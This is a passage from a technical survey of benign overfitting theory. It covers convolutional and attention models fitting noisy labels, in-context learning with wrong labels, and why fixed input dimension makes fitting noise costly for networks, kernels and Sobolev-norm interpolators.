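| Harmful overfitting when the signal is weak | Not treated | Proved |

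### How far this goes beyond linear models

On XOR data, the part of the network that predicts does something no linear classifier can, which answers the objection that the networks in the two-cluster theorems did not. Lazy training would also fail here, at least under the conditions for the fully connected network. On nearly orthogonal inputs, the lazy kernel is close to a multiple of x·z plus a small quadratic term, and only the quadratic term can tell the classes apart. At a new input, the quadratic terms contribute a total of order n‖μ‖⁴/d. The linear terms leave a random remainder of order √n‖μ‖², because the clusters never cancel exactly, and this remainder is larger by a factor of at least n^1.5. A lazy network would therefore stay near chance, so the neurons must move for the network to predict well.

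The network can still fit wrong labels in much the same way as before, because each one's input is almost perpendicular to all the others. Xu and colleagues require the cosine between any two training inputs to be at most 2/(Cn²), and they say that their proof relies crucially on this near-orthogonality. Frei and colleagues saw accuracy drop when n was much larger than d, which suggests that the requirement is not just a weakness of the proofs.

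In Montanari and Urbani's regression model, which also has a nonlinear target, the network unlearns the signal direction while fitting the noise, and the neurons' components along that direction shrink to order 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. On XOR clusters, the corresponding components keep growing while the wrong labels stay fitted. One likely reason for the difference is the number of examples per input dimension, which is αm in the regression model, or 30 when α = 0.3 and m = 100. The inputs there are far from orthogonal, so the network cannot fit one label without affecting its fit to the others.

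Researchers have also worked out when networks with quadratic activations can fit noisy labels from a quadratic target. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) puts the limit for purely random labels at about d²/4 examples, far more than the input dimension d. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives a corresponding threshold for gradient flow and describes the outcome there as vanishing training error "but potentially poor generalization". These networks can therefore fit noise even when there are far more examples than input dimensions, but no proof yet shows that a network which learns such a target can do so harmlessly.

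## Convolutional and attention models that learn signal and memorise noise

The convolutional network that Meng and colleagues trained on XOR data belongs to a line of work in which each input's signal and noise are in separate patches. This separation lets researchers track, step by step, how much of each filter responds to the signal and how much to individual training examples. Researchers have since applied the same method to simple models of attention, the central component of the transformers behind today's language models.

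### The patch model

In the basic version, the signal patch is ỹμ, where ỹ is the true label and μ is the fixed vector, as before. The noise patch ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_ξ in each of its d coordinates and carries no information about the label. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the idea of separate signal and noise patches from photographs, where only some regions show the object.

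The network applies every filter w to both patches and adds the results:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ ±[φ(w·ỹμ) + φ(w·ξ)].

Here m filters have a plus sign and another m have a minus sign. Training changes the filters but not the signs.

Every gradient step adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each training noise patch to a filter. At any moment, a filter with a plus sign therefore has the form

w = w₀ + γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

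where w₀ is its initial value and the sum runs over the training examples. The signal coefficient γ is roughly the response to μ that the filter has learned. The memorisation coefficient ρᵢ is roughly its learned response to the noise patch of example i. In a filter with a minus sign, γ enters with the opposite sign.

### The race between the coefficients

One gradient step of size s changes the coefficients by

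γ: (s‖μ‖²/nm) Σ ±gᵢ φ′(w·ỹᵢμ)

ρᵢ: ±(s‖ξᵢ‖²/nm) gᵢ φ′(w·ξᵢ),

where gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))) is again the weight of example i in the gradient. In the first line, correctly labelled examples count positively and mislabelled ones negatively. In the second, the sign is positive if the recorded label matches the sign of the filter.

All n examples contribute to γ, whereas each ρᵢ depends on a single example. But ‖ξᵢ‖² is about σ_ξ²d, usually much larger than ‖μ‖². The outcome therefore depends on n and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_ξ√d), which compares the lengths of the two patches.

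Cao and colleagues use the activation max(0, z)^q with q above 2. Its slope increases with z, so a coefficient that is ahead grows faster and faster. Take q = 3, and let the initial weights have standard deviation σ₀. A quantity that starts at size c and grows at rate kc² takes a time of about 1/(kc) to become large. Ignoring constants, the response to the signal starts at σ₀‖μ‖ with k = s‖μ‖²/m, and the response to a noise patch starts at σ₀σ_ξ√d with k = sσ_ξ²d/(nm). The signal wins if

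m/(sσ₀‖μ‖³) < nm/(sσ₀(σ_ξ√d)³),

which simplifies to n·SNR³ > 1.

For general q, Cao and colleagues prove that the network learns mostly signal or mostly noise, depending on n·SNR^q. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the training loss becomes arbitrarily small, the test loss is also small, and the memorisation coefficients stay near their initial size. If it is small enough, the network fits its training data by memorising the noise patches, the signal coefficient hardly grows, and the test loss stays above a positive constant.

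All the labels in this analysis are correct, so on the good side of the threshold the network fits its training set through the signal alone. That isn't benign overfitting in the sense used here. Cao and colleagues remark that flipped labels would not change their main message, but they do change the task, because the signal in a mislabelled example doesn't match its label and the network can fit that label only through the noise patch.

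### A sharp threshold with flipped labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, add label flips and use the ordinary ReLU. A ReLU has slope 1 wherever it is active, so a coefficient doesn't grow faster because it is larger. They prove that the ratio of the signal coefficient γ to the sum of the positive memorisation coefficients ρᵢ stays of order SNR² throughout training. The signal and memorisation coefficients therefore grow together, with γ about n·SNR² times as large as a typical ρᵢ.

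The proof shows that the weights gᵢ stay balanced, so the mislabelled examples can't drag γ down. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett did the same for two clusters, but their proof relied on a smooth activation. Kou and colleagues instead show that once a filter responds to the noise patch of an example with a matching label, it keeps responding to that patch for the rest of training.

Their theorem assumes that d is well above both n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_ξ², that ‖μ‖² is at least of order σ_ξ² log n, and that η is below a constant. The width only needs to grow like log n. Training then makes the loss as small as desired, and

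- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times σ_ξ⁴d, the error against noisy labels is at most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ_ξ⁴d));
- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at most a smaller constant times σ_ξ⁴d, the error is at least η + 0.1.

The averaging argument for two clusters gives the same threshold. If every memorisation coefficient equals 1, γ is about n·SNR² and the response to a new noise patch is about √(n/d). The squared ratio of γ to this response is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_ξ⁴d).

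Take n = 400, d = 1,000,000 and σ_ξ = 1, and ignore constants:

| | ‖μ‖ = 20 | ‖μ‖ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a memorised noise patch | 1 | 1 |
| Response to the signal, n‖μ‖²/(σ_ξ²d) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Response to a new noise patch, √(n/d) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_ξ⁴d) | 64 | 0.25 |

In both columns, a mislabelled training example gets a push of 1 towards its recorded label and a much smaller push away from it, so the network interpolates. At a new input, the first network's signal is eight times as large as the noise, and mistakes are extremely rare. The second network's signal is only half as large as the noise. If 0.25 is below the theorem's unspecified constant, the second network's error against noisy labels is at least 20% when 10% of labels are flipped.

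The benign network also memorises noise. It responds about six times as strongly to each training example's noise as to the signal, whether the label is right or wrong.

The lower bound of 0.1 comes from a counting argument. Call a noise patch bad if it shifts the output by more than the signal does. When the signal is weak, Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ_ξ, such that for every ξ at least one of ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v is bad. The probabilities that each of the four is bad therefore add up to at least 1. Since ξ and −ξ are equally likely, and adding v changes a probability by at most 0.03, a new noise patch is bad with probability at least 0.22. A bad patch pushes the output towards the wrong class half of the time, so the clean test error is at least 0.11.

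The conditions on d are probably stricter than necessary. Kou and colleagues trained a network with 20 examples, 10% flipped labels, d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ_ξ = 1. Here n² is 400 and n‖μ‖² is 500, both above d, so the theorem does not apply. The training loss still went to zero, and the test error reached 10%, the best achievable. The threshold ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_ξ⁴d) was 125.

The threshold depends strongly on the activation. For n = 400 and d = 1,000,000, it is ‖μ‖ ≈ 7 for ReLU and about 136 under the formula of Cao and colleagues for q = 3, although their theorem would need many more dimensions than this. Between these two values, noise memorisation dominates signal learning in the q = 3 network, whereas a ReLU network learns enough of the signal to predict well.

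### Noise that differs between classes

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that overparameterised networks rarely show the harmful overfitting these theorems predict. They also cite experiments by Feldman and Zhang (2020) suggesting that, when the data contain many rare cases, networks need to memorise unusual examples to predict as well as possible, whereas memorisation can only hurt prediction in the patch model. Xu and Chen attribute the mismatch to the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every class.

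The first part of the objection holds at best for ordinary labels. When Mallinar and colleagues flipped labels and trained standard image networks until they fit every training label, the extra error persisted as n grew. The second part is a real gap in the model, since images in different classes vary in different ways. For example, handwritten 1s vary mostly in their slant, and 8s in the shape of their loops.

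In the revised model, the noise patch of class k still has mean zero, but its covariance depends on k. Let V_jk be the average squared inner product between a noise patch from class j and one from class k, and let n_k be the number of training examples in class k, whose signal is μ_k. Training makes the loss as small as desired, and two ratios govern the test error in class k:

n_k²‖μ_k‖⁴/(n_j V_jk) and n_k V_kk/(n_j V_jk).

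If the first ratio is large for every other class j, the network classifies new inputs from class k by their signal. When the noise is identical across classes and the classes are of equal size, V_jk equals σ_ξ⁴d, and this condition reduces to the threshold of Kou and colleagues. If the second ratio is large, memorised noise helps the network classify what Xu and Chen call long-tailed inputs. If both ratios are small, the error stays above a constant.

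Memorised noise can help prediction because of the ReLU. Noise patches ξ and −ξ are equally likely, so a linear function of the noise patch is as likely to favour the wrong class as the right one. But a ReLU filter keeps positive responses and blocks negative ones. Filters that have memorised noise from class k respond to new noise from the same class with a typical size of √V_kk, and to noise from class j with only √V_jk. Their total output is therefore larger for class k, even if the signal is almost absent.

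Xu and Chen tested this on five synthetic classes with 100 training examples each, raising the noise variance in one direction per class. When the second ratio was high, test accuracy was close to optimal even with almost no signal. But in that case the "noise" identifies the class and could equally be called a hidden signal, so the result doesn't show that memorising uninformative noise is useful.

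The theorem defines long-tailed inputs through the trained network, as those whose noise patch gets an unusually strong response from the filters of the correct class, so it is not surprising that the network does well on them. If all classes grow at the same rate, the second ratio does not change, so more data does not drive this bound to zero. In the synthetic experiments, accuracy based on the noise alone also stayed about level as the training set grew.

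The second ratio suggests an explanation for a known problem with unbalanced data. If class j gains examples and class k does not, the bound for long-tailed inputs of class k gets worse, because memorised noise from the larger class outweighs the rest. Xu and Chen connect this to earlier experiments in which discarding examples from a majority group reduced the error on a minority group.

They also ran a test on real images, scoring each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image by how much it adds to the squared size of its class's covariance matrix. Scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects scored high. Removing these images before training reduced test accuracy much more than removing the same share of low-scoring ones. This confirms that unusual examples are valuable, but removing them might also reduce the accuracy of a method that memorised nothing. Neither the theory nor the experiments included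 flipped labels. A mislabelled photograph would probably also look unusual for its class, and memorising it brings no benefit.

### Flipping labels on purpose

If memorisation ruins prediction when the signal is weak, preventing it should help. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove this for a training method that flips each label afresh with a small probability before every gradient step. Their data follow the patch model with correct labels, the activation is max(0, z)², and n·SNR² is well below 1, where memorisation is harmful according to the Cao formula with q = 2.

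Ordinary gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small training loss, but its test error is at least 24%. With random flips, the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) at a suitable stopping time.

This follows from the update rule for ρᵢ. The better the network has memorised an example, the larger gᵢ becomes when the label flips, and the more memorisation that step undoes. The memorisation coefficients therefore stay below a constant. The signal coefficient combines contributions from all n examples, most of which have unflipped labels, so it keeps growing, although learning the signal takes longer than memorising would have.

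The training loss also stays above a constant, so the network that predicts well does not fit its labels closely, much like the early-stopped networks of Mallinar and colleagues. Huang and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of photographs from part of CIFAR-10 and trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on them. Random flips improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew as more noise was added.

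### A single attention head

A convolutional filter treats all patches alike, but attention can choose between them. Its input is a list of T vectors, called tokens. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) study the model

f(X) = v·(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T), with a_t = exp(p·x_t)/Σ exp(p·x_u).

The vector p gives each token a score, and the formula on the right, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The vector v then classifies the weighted average. Training adjusts both p and v.

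One token in each input carries the signal, which is μ₁ for one class and μ₂ for the other. These two vectors are perpendicular and have length ‖μ‖. The other tokens are Gaussian noise of variance 1, perpendicular to both signals. Some labels are flipped at random. The theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least 36(T − 1)²d/n, so the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/√d must be of order 1/√n or more. When training starts from zero, the model overfits benignly after two gradient steps.

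In the first step, p does not change because v is still zero. Every token keeps the weight 1/T, and v becomes an average of the training tokens multiplied by their labels. With T = 2, η = 0.05 and the weakest signal the theorem allows, the signal contributes about 16 times as much to the output for a training example as the example's own noise token does. The model therefore predicts the true class everywhere, so it classifies new inputs well but does not fit any of the mislabelled training examples.

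Those examples now have the largest weights in the gradient, so they dominate the second step. Their noise tokens contribute heavily to v, and p shifts attention towards them. In the same case, the noise token of a mislabelled example receives at least 97% of the attention, while the signal token of a correctly labelled one keeps at least about half. The model fits every recorded label, and a new input contains no memorised noise token that could draw attention away from its signal.

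For the convolutional network to fit a wrong label, the example's noise patch has to outweigh its signal patch, which is why Kou and colleagues need ‖μ‖² to be well below σ_ξ²d/n. Attention can instead put almost no weight on the signal token in that one example, so a strong signal does not prevent interpolation.

Doing all this in two steps requires a step size within 2% of a particular value. With a smaller step size, the model in one experiment needed about 150 iterations to reach the same result, but the theorem does not cover that case.

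For longer training, Magen and colleagues analyse the p and v that achieve the largest margin within given limits on their length, which is roughly what gradient descent with weight decay favours. Comparing lengths explains where the threshold lies. Suppose attention picks out exactly one token per example. To fit n labels by their noise tokens alone, v needs a squared length of about n/d. To fit the correct labels by the signal and only the wrong ones by noise, it needs about

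2/‖μ‖² + ηn/d.

The second is shorter once ‖μ‖² exceeds 2d/((1 − η)n). Magen and colleagues prove that the solution overfits benignly if ‖μ‖² is above a constant times d/n. If ‖μ‖² is below a smaller constant times d/n, the two-token model still fits all the labels, but its clean test error is at least 1/16.

For n = 400 and d = 1,000,000, the maximum-margin attention model's d/n threshold corresponds to ‖μ‖ = 50, compared with 7 for the ReLU convolutional network. Ignoring constants, at ‖μ‖ = 20 the convolutional network would overfit benignly and the attention model harmfully. Attention's ability to select tokens can help the model use the signal, but it also lets the model rely on noise whenever that fits the training data with smaller weights.

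### Attention with more moving parts

In a transformer, the query and key matrices produce attention scores, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. The value matrix transforms the tokens before the model averages them. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains all three matrices, together with a linear output layer, on inputs with one signal token and one noise token.

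They find the same dividing line. If n·SNR² is above a constant, attention shifts towards the signal after an initial phase of training, and training then converges with a test error close to η. If n·SNR² is too small, attention shifts towards the noise instead. The training loss still becomes small, but the test loss stays above about 0.48 even without label noise. The model could still be better than guessing under this bound, because a model that always outputs zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

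In this paper's data model, the signal token follows the recorded label, not the true one. Flipping a label therefore flips the signal too, which makes the example indistinguishable from a correctly labelled one. The model never has to memorise noise to fit a wrong label, so the theorem does not establish benign overfitting in the sense of Magen and colleagues. The theorem also requires the dimension d to be at least of order n⁴/ε⁴ for n examples and a training loss of ε, which is on the order of a trillion for 10 examples and a loss of 0.01.

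Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, consider a similar model, with correct labels and a fixed output layer. Adversarial training means fitting each example after an adversary has changed it in the most damaging way allowed, here by moving every token by up to a distance τ. The effect depends on how τ compares with the signal:

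- If τ is below about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the size of the query and key vectors, attention learns much as in ordinary training. The model predicts well if n·SNR² is above a constant.
- If τ is larger but still below a constant times ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned. All tokens keep nearly equal weights, and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still predict well, but it needs n·SNR² to be of order 1/ε and takes longer to train.
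- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, the adversary can erase the signal token, and every classifier has an error of at least 25% on perturbed inputs.

In the first two cases, the error on unperturbed inputs is at most exp(−C‖μ‖²/σ_ξ²). The adversary multiplies the exponent by (1 − τ/‖μ‖)², so a perturbation half as long as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter of its size. No labels are wrong here, so the model overfits the noise in the inputs.

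### Wrong labels in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In this setting, interpolation can also mean reproducing the wrong labels among those examples. Frei and Vardi studied this theoretically in 2024, and Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) followed up with experiments in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*.

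Each task is a two-cluster problem with its own randomly chosen μ. The model sees N labelled examples and a new input x, and outputs

(1/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ·(Wx),

where W is a single d × d matrix trained on many such tasks. Because all directions of μ are equally likely, a natural solution for W is a multiple of the identity. The model then classifies by the plain average of the examples, just as in the averaging argument, and it fits wrong labels for the same reason.

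One run that Chandrupatla and colleagues present as benign had d = 1,000, N = 20, ‖μ‖ ≈ 9 and 20% flipped labels. If W is the identity, and ignoring the common factor 1/N, a mislabelled example pushes its own output towards the wrong label by about 1,080, while the signal in the other 19 examples pushes it back by about 920 on average. The model should therefore fit most of the wrong labels but not all of them. This meets the paper's definition, which requires high accuracy on the noisy examples but not a perfect fit. On a new input, the signal of about 970 is several times larger than the noise from the memorised inputs.

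The paper also reports tests of gpt-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on such tasks written as text. These tests vary the dimension, the number of examples and the signal strength, but they do not flip labels. The evidence on wrong labels concerns only the one-matrix model, which has no softmax and cannot attend to some examples more than others.

### The distance to a full transformer

A full transformer encodes token order and stacks many layers, each with several attention heads, a feed-forward network and residual connections. The attention head that Magen and colleagues analyse has two trained vectors and ignores token order. The models with query, key and value matrices are closer to a full transformer, but they have only one attention layer and no separate feed-forward network.

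The attention theorems make less realistic assumptions about the data than about the architecture. In all of them, one token holds the entire signal, and it is the same vector in every input of a class. In real text, the evidence for the next word is spread over many tokens and takes a different form each time, so learning to detect one direction would not be enough.

The requirement on the dimension d is also restrictive, because d is now the length of a token vector, not of the whole input. For the maximum-margin result, Magen and colleagues require d to be at least of order n² log n. With token vectors of 4,096 numbers and a constant of 1, that allows about 34 training examples. Their theorem for two gradient steps raises the required d by a factor of 1/η², where η is the flip rate, which reduces the limit to about five examples when η is 10%.

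Experiments go somewhat further than the proofs. Magen and colleagues report that multi-layer transformers behave similarly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained a realistic vision transformer on photographs with added pixel noise, and accuracy again depended on both enough examples and a strong enough signal. But their labels were correct, so these experiments test how well a transformer classifies noisy images, not whether it can fit wrong labels without harming its predictions.

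## How input dimension and smoothness decide the cost of fitting noise

Almost every proof of benign overfitting in trained networks requires the input dimension d to be far larger than the number of training examples n. If d stays fixed, a reasonably smooth predictor that fits noisy labels tends to keep a positive excess risk as n grows. Overfitting can still be benign in fixed dimension if the predictor has very narrow spikes around its training inputs, but this requires a specially designed kernel, activation or set of initial weights.

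### How much space a wrong label takes up

Suppose the n training inputs are spread over a region of volume one. Each is typically about n^(−1/d) from its nearest neighbour, and a ball of that radius has a volume of order 1/n. A smooth predictor that fits a wrong label stays wrong for some fraction of that distance, so it errs on a volume of order 1/n around that input. The ηn wrong labels together cause errors on a total volume of order η. More data reduces the volume affected by each wrong label but adds wrong labels in the same proportion, so the total doesn't shrink.

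That share depends on the dimension d. If the predictor recovers in half the distance, the volume of each region falls by a factor of 2^d, which is 2 in one dimension, about 1,000 in ten and about 10^30 in a hundred.

The same thing happens on a sphere of radius one. Suppose correcting for a wrong label affects every new input whose inner product with the mislabelled input exceeds 1/2. These inputs make up a third of a circle and a quarter of an ordinary sphere, but less than four millionths of a sphere in 100 dimensions. When d is far larger than n, the corrections almost never affect a new input.

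### Learning that every label is +1

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, turn this picture into theorems for the simplest possible task, the one Mallinar and colleagues had tested on a 10-dimensional sphere. The true label is always +1, and each training label flips to −1 with probability η. The network has two layers and trained thresholds:

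f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Adding thresholds b to a single hidden layer keeps the network homogeneous, because multiplying every a, w and b by c multiplies the output by c². The KKT theorem therefore applies once the network has fitted every label.

In one dimension, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, Kornowski and colleagues prove that when n is large, every KKT point has a clean test error between

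cη⁵ and C√η,

where c and C are constants. The result doesn't depend on the width. For small η, overfitting is therefore tempered.

The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring inputs that all have the label −1. A given run of five has this pattern with probability η⁵, so there are about η⁵n such runs. The network is negative at all five inputs. Using a lemma that Safran, Vardi and Lee proved in 2022, Kornowski and colleagues show that at a KKT point the network also stays negative throughout at least one of the four gaps between them, so it misclassifies every new input that lands there. Most gaps have length of order 1/n, so the total length of these negative gaps is of order η⁵.

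The upper bound depends on how often the label changes from one input to the next, which is at most about 2ηn times. The same earlier analysis shows that a KKT network has at most a constant multiple of that many linear pieces. Functions with so few pieces can produce every possible labelling of only about ηn points, so a standard uniform convergence bound limits the error to a multiple of √(ηn/n) = √η. Uniform convergence is enough here because the proof only has to show that the error is small, not that it vanishes.

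At η = 0.1, the two powers are 0.00001 and 0.32, so the theorem barely constrains the size of the error. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to η, up to constants, for KKT points that are also local optima of the margin problem.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes every function that fits labelled one-dimensional data by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Wherever the label changes between neighbouring inputs, the function runs in a straight line from one label to the other. It bends only within stretches of equal labels, and only in the direction that keeps it away from zero.

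Drabik and colleagues' description shows how such a network classifies new inputs, although they do not analyse label noise in this theorem. Its output crosses zero exactly halfway between neighbouring training points with different labels, and never between neighbours with the same label. The network therefore classifies every new input as the nearest-neighbour rule does, so its clean test error tends to η. This gives a noise profile with slope one, as Mallinar and colleagues observed for image networks, but the argument covers only one input dimension.

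However, training may not reach the smallest weights. Drabik and colleagues give an example with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and alternating labels. Half the squared length of the weights, excluding the thresholds, is 6 at the optimum but 7 or 11 at other KKT points. Adding a skip connection, a linear function of x that is excluded from the norm, makes every KKT point optimal. But it also breaks homogeneity, so the theorem that training converges to a KKT point no longer applies.

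### The same task in high dimension

For inputs on a sphere, Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign when d is at least of order n², up to logarithms, and η is below a constant. The result also requires the squared length of the weights to be at most c/√η times the smallest possible. Under these conditions, the clean test error falls exponentially with d.

The thresholds cause this. At a new input, the output is roughly the constant Σ aⱼφ(bⱼ), because the input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to the weight vectors. The network predicts +1 if this constant is positive and not too small. With such a constant, the network only has to correct the ηn wrong labels instead of fitting about n labels one by one, so it needs much smaller weights when η is small. A network with nearly the smallest weights must therefore use the constant.

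A second theorem drops the assumption about the length of the weights, so it covers every KKT point. However, it fixes the output weights at +1 or −1 and requires d to be of order n⁴m⁴ and η to be at most of order 1/m². For 1,000 neurons, that limits the flip rate to about one in a million, ignoring constants. Kornowski and colleagues attribute the dependence on width to their proof technique.

Without thresholds, a network with two neurons that fits even one label of −1 has a clean test error of at least 1/2. One of its output weights must be negative, so its output can be positive only where the other neuron is active, which is at most half of the sphere. Wider networks can also do badly. If the training inputs are exactly perpendicular and k labels are wrong, some KKT points have a clean test error of at least 1/2 − 2^(−k). The networks in the two-cluster theorems had no thresholds either,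 but the best classifier there was a linear function through the origin. Here the correct label is constant, and such a function cannot represent it.

Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples, with flip rates from 5% to 50%, to see what happens between one dimension and very many. All of the networks fitted every label. As d increased relative to n, the clean test error gradually fell from roughly proportional to η to nearly zero, and it did so well before d reached the size that the theorem requires. However, for flip rates near 50%, the error stayed clearly above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Networks with 50 neurons, 3,000 neurons or three layers gave almost the same curves. The paper leaves open what can be proved for fixed dimensions above one, or when d grows only in proportion to n.

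### Regression on a line

In regression, the height of a spike matters as well as its width. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study the two-layer network that fits noisy labels on the interval from 0 to 1 with the smallest weights. The network can use as many neurons as it needs and has an unpenalized skip connection.

Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would be tempered, because each prediction lies between two labels. The smallest-weight network does something slightly different. Suppose four neighbouring labels are −1, +1, +1 and −1, with a gap of length ℓ between the middle two inputs and a gap of length h on either side. Straight lines would run flat at +1 across the middle gap and bend at both ends of it. If the labels further out make the curve bend the other way at the outer two inputs, the network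 instead extends the two sloping lines until they meet. It bends only once, but overshoots to a height of

1 + ℓ/h.

With equal gaps the peak is 2. If the outer gaps are a hundred times shorter than the middle one, it is 101.

Random inputs produce such close neighbours often enough to matter. For small t, both outer gaps are shorter than t times the average gap with probability about t², and the peak is then about 1/t. If we measure error by the average of |f(x) − y|^p, the contribution of these peaks is roughly

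∫ 2t^(1−p) dt, from 0 to 1,

which equals 2/(2 − p) for p below 2 and is infinite from p = 2 onwards. Joshi and colleagues prove that the error behaves in this way. The type of overfitting therefore depends on how we measure error:

| Error measure | Random inputs | Evenly spaced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (p = 1), for a typical training set | Tempered | Tempered |
| Squared error (p = 2), for a typical training set | Catastrophic | Tempered |
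| Absolute error, averaged over training sets | Infinite | Tempered |

Evenly spaced inputs avoid the problem because a peak can then be at most about twice as high as the labels. The average in the last row is infinite because, at each end of the interval, the network extends the line through the two outermost points, and this line is extremely steep if their inputs nearly coincide. Mallinar and colleagues defined their three categories by the average over training sets, so under their definition even the absolute error would count as catastrophic.

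The result for squared error is catastrophic, but the error appears to grow slowly with the number of examples n. Among n random inputs, the smallest t is about 1/√n. Cutting off the integral there gives log n, so this rough calculation suggests that the error triples as n grows from a thousand to a billion.

These results are consistent with the tempered classification results, because a classifier uses only the sign of the output, so a tall spike causes no more errors than a short one of the same width. The regression results also depend on which weights the norm includes. If it leaves out the thresholds, joining the points with straight lines also minimises it, and that interpolator is tempered for squared error too. It is also unclear whether training selects the smallest-weight network in regression, although Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient descent produced similar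 spikes.

### Smooth interpolators in any fixed dimension

For kernel machines, there are proven results in more than one dimension. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, study the Laplacian kernel when the user may choose its width after seeing the data. They assume that the input dimension d is odd, the noise is +1 or −1, the true function is smooth and not identically zero, and the density of the inputs is bounded above and below. They prove that, with high probability, the excess risk stays above a positive constant for every width.

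The proof compares w with the typical distance between inputs, n^(−1/d):

- If w is no smaller than a constant multiple of this distance, the interpolator is too smooth to recover quickly from a noisy label, so it is wrong over a neighbourhood of each one.
- If w is much smaller, the interpolator drops back towards zero between training inputs and misses the signal.

The two cases overlap, so no width works. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to every fixed dimension d, for kernels whose norm measures derivatives up to an order s between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplacian kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, which is in this range when d > 2.

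Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, cover a broader family that includes the Gaussian, Laplacian and Cauchy kernels, again for any width. They place the inputs on an evenly spaced grid, which allows them to calculate the error exactly. On a circle with n grid points, waves with frequencies i, i + n, i + 2n and so on take the same values at every training input. The interpolator divides whatever it sees at frequency i among all of these waves, in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients. The noise cost is then

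(σ²/n) Σ 1/Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the squared sum of those coefficients divided by the sum of their squares. This is the effective rank Rₖ from linear regression, applied to waves that the training data cannot tell apart. In a smooth kernel the coefficients fall quickly, so nearly all the noise goes into one or two waves, Rᵢ stays small, and the noise cost doesn't vanish. A narrower kernel has flatter coefficients and spreads the noise over more waves, but it spreads the signal in the same way and loses it.

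The grid assumption affects how harmful overfitting appears. Since Rᵢ is at least 1, noise adds at most σ² to the error on the circular grid, even for the Gaussian kernel, whereas Mallinar and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation and predicted unbounded error for that kernel. Overfitting with Gaussian kernels may be much less harmful when no two inputs are unusually close, as with the one-dimensional networks of Joshi and colleagues.

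Both kernel results concern exact interpolators with the smallest norm, whereas real training stops before the fit is exact or the norm is minimal. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) removes this limitation for kernels in the range that Buchholz covered. It shows that, with high probability, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ² for every function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the smallest interpolating norm. Gradient descent that stops late and ridge regression with too small a penalty both satisfy these conditions.

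Haas and colleagues apply this to the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, so infinitely wide lazy networks do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension. Mallinar and colleagues had predicted that the excess risk of such networks is σ²/d. This result confirms part of that prediction, but the proof gives no value for the constant. Another theorem covers much smoother kernels on a sphere, but it bounds only the excess risk averaged over training sets.

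In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar and colleagues go beyond kernels. They measure a function by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of the function and its derivatives up to order s, with each size computed from an average p-th power. Kernel methods correspond to p = 2. For any p, they study all interpolators whose norm is at most B times the smallest possible, and prove that with high probability the excess risk is at least

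C B^(−pd/(sp − d)),

where C does not depend on n. The theorem allows noise whose variance changes with the input, and most of the usual regression losses.

The proof follows the geometric picture. Karhadkar and colleagues construct one interpolator by placing a separate bump at each training input, and its norm is an upper bound on the smallest norm. Any other interpolator with a similar norm can be steep around only some of the training inputs. It must therefore stay close to the wrong value throughout a ball with a radius of order n^(−1/d) around each of a constant share of the noisy inputs. The volumes of these balls add up to a constant.

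The dependence on B shows how rough the fitted function would have to be to avoid the harm. With d = 3, p = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is 6, so doubling B, the allowed norm, divides the guaranteed excess risk by 64. Overfitting can be benign only if B grows without limit as n grows.

The theorem requires s to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. The upper limit probably comes from the proof, because very close pairs of inputs need steep bumps, and for larger s a few such pairs could dominate the norm. This limit excludes the one-dimensional networks of Joshi and colleagues, whose norm measures the total size of the second derivative. That norm corresponds to s = 2 and p = 1, and with d = 1 the limit is 1.5.

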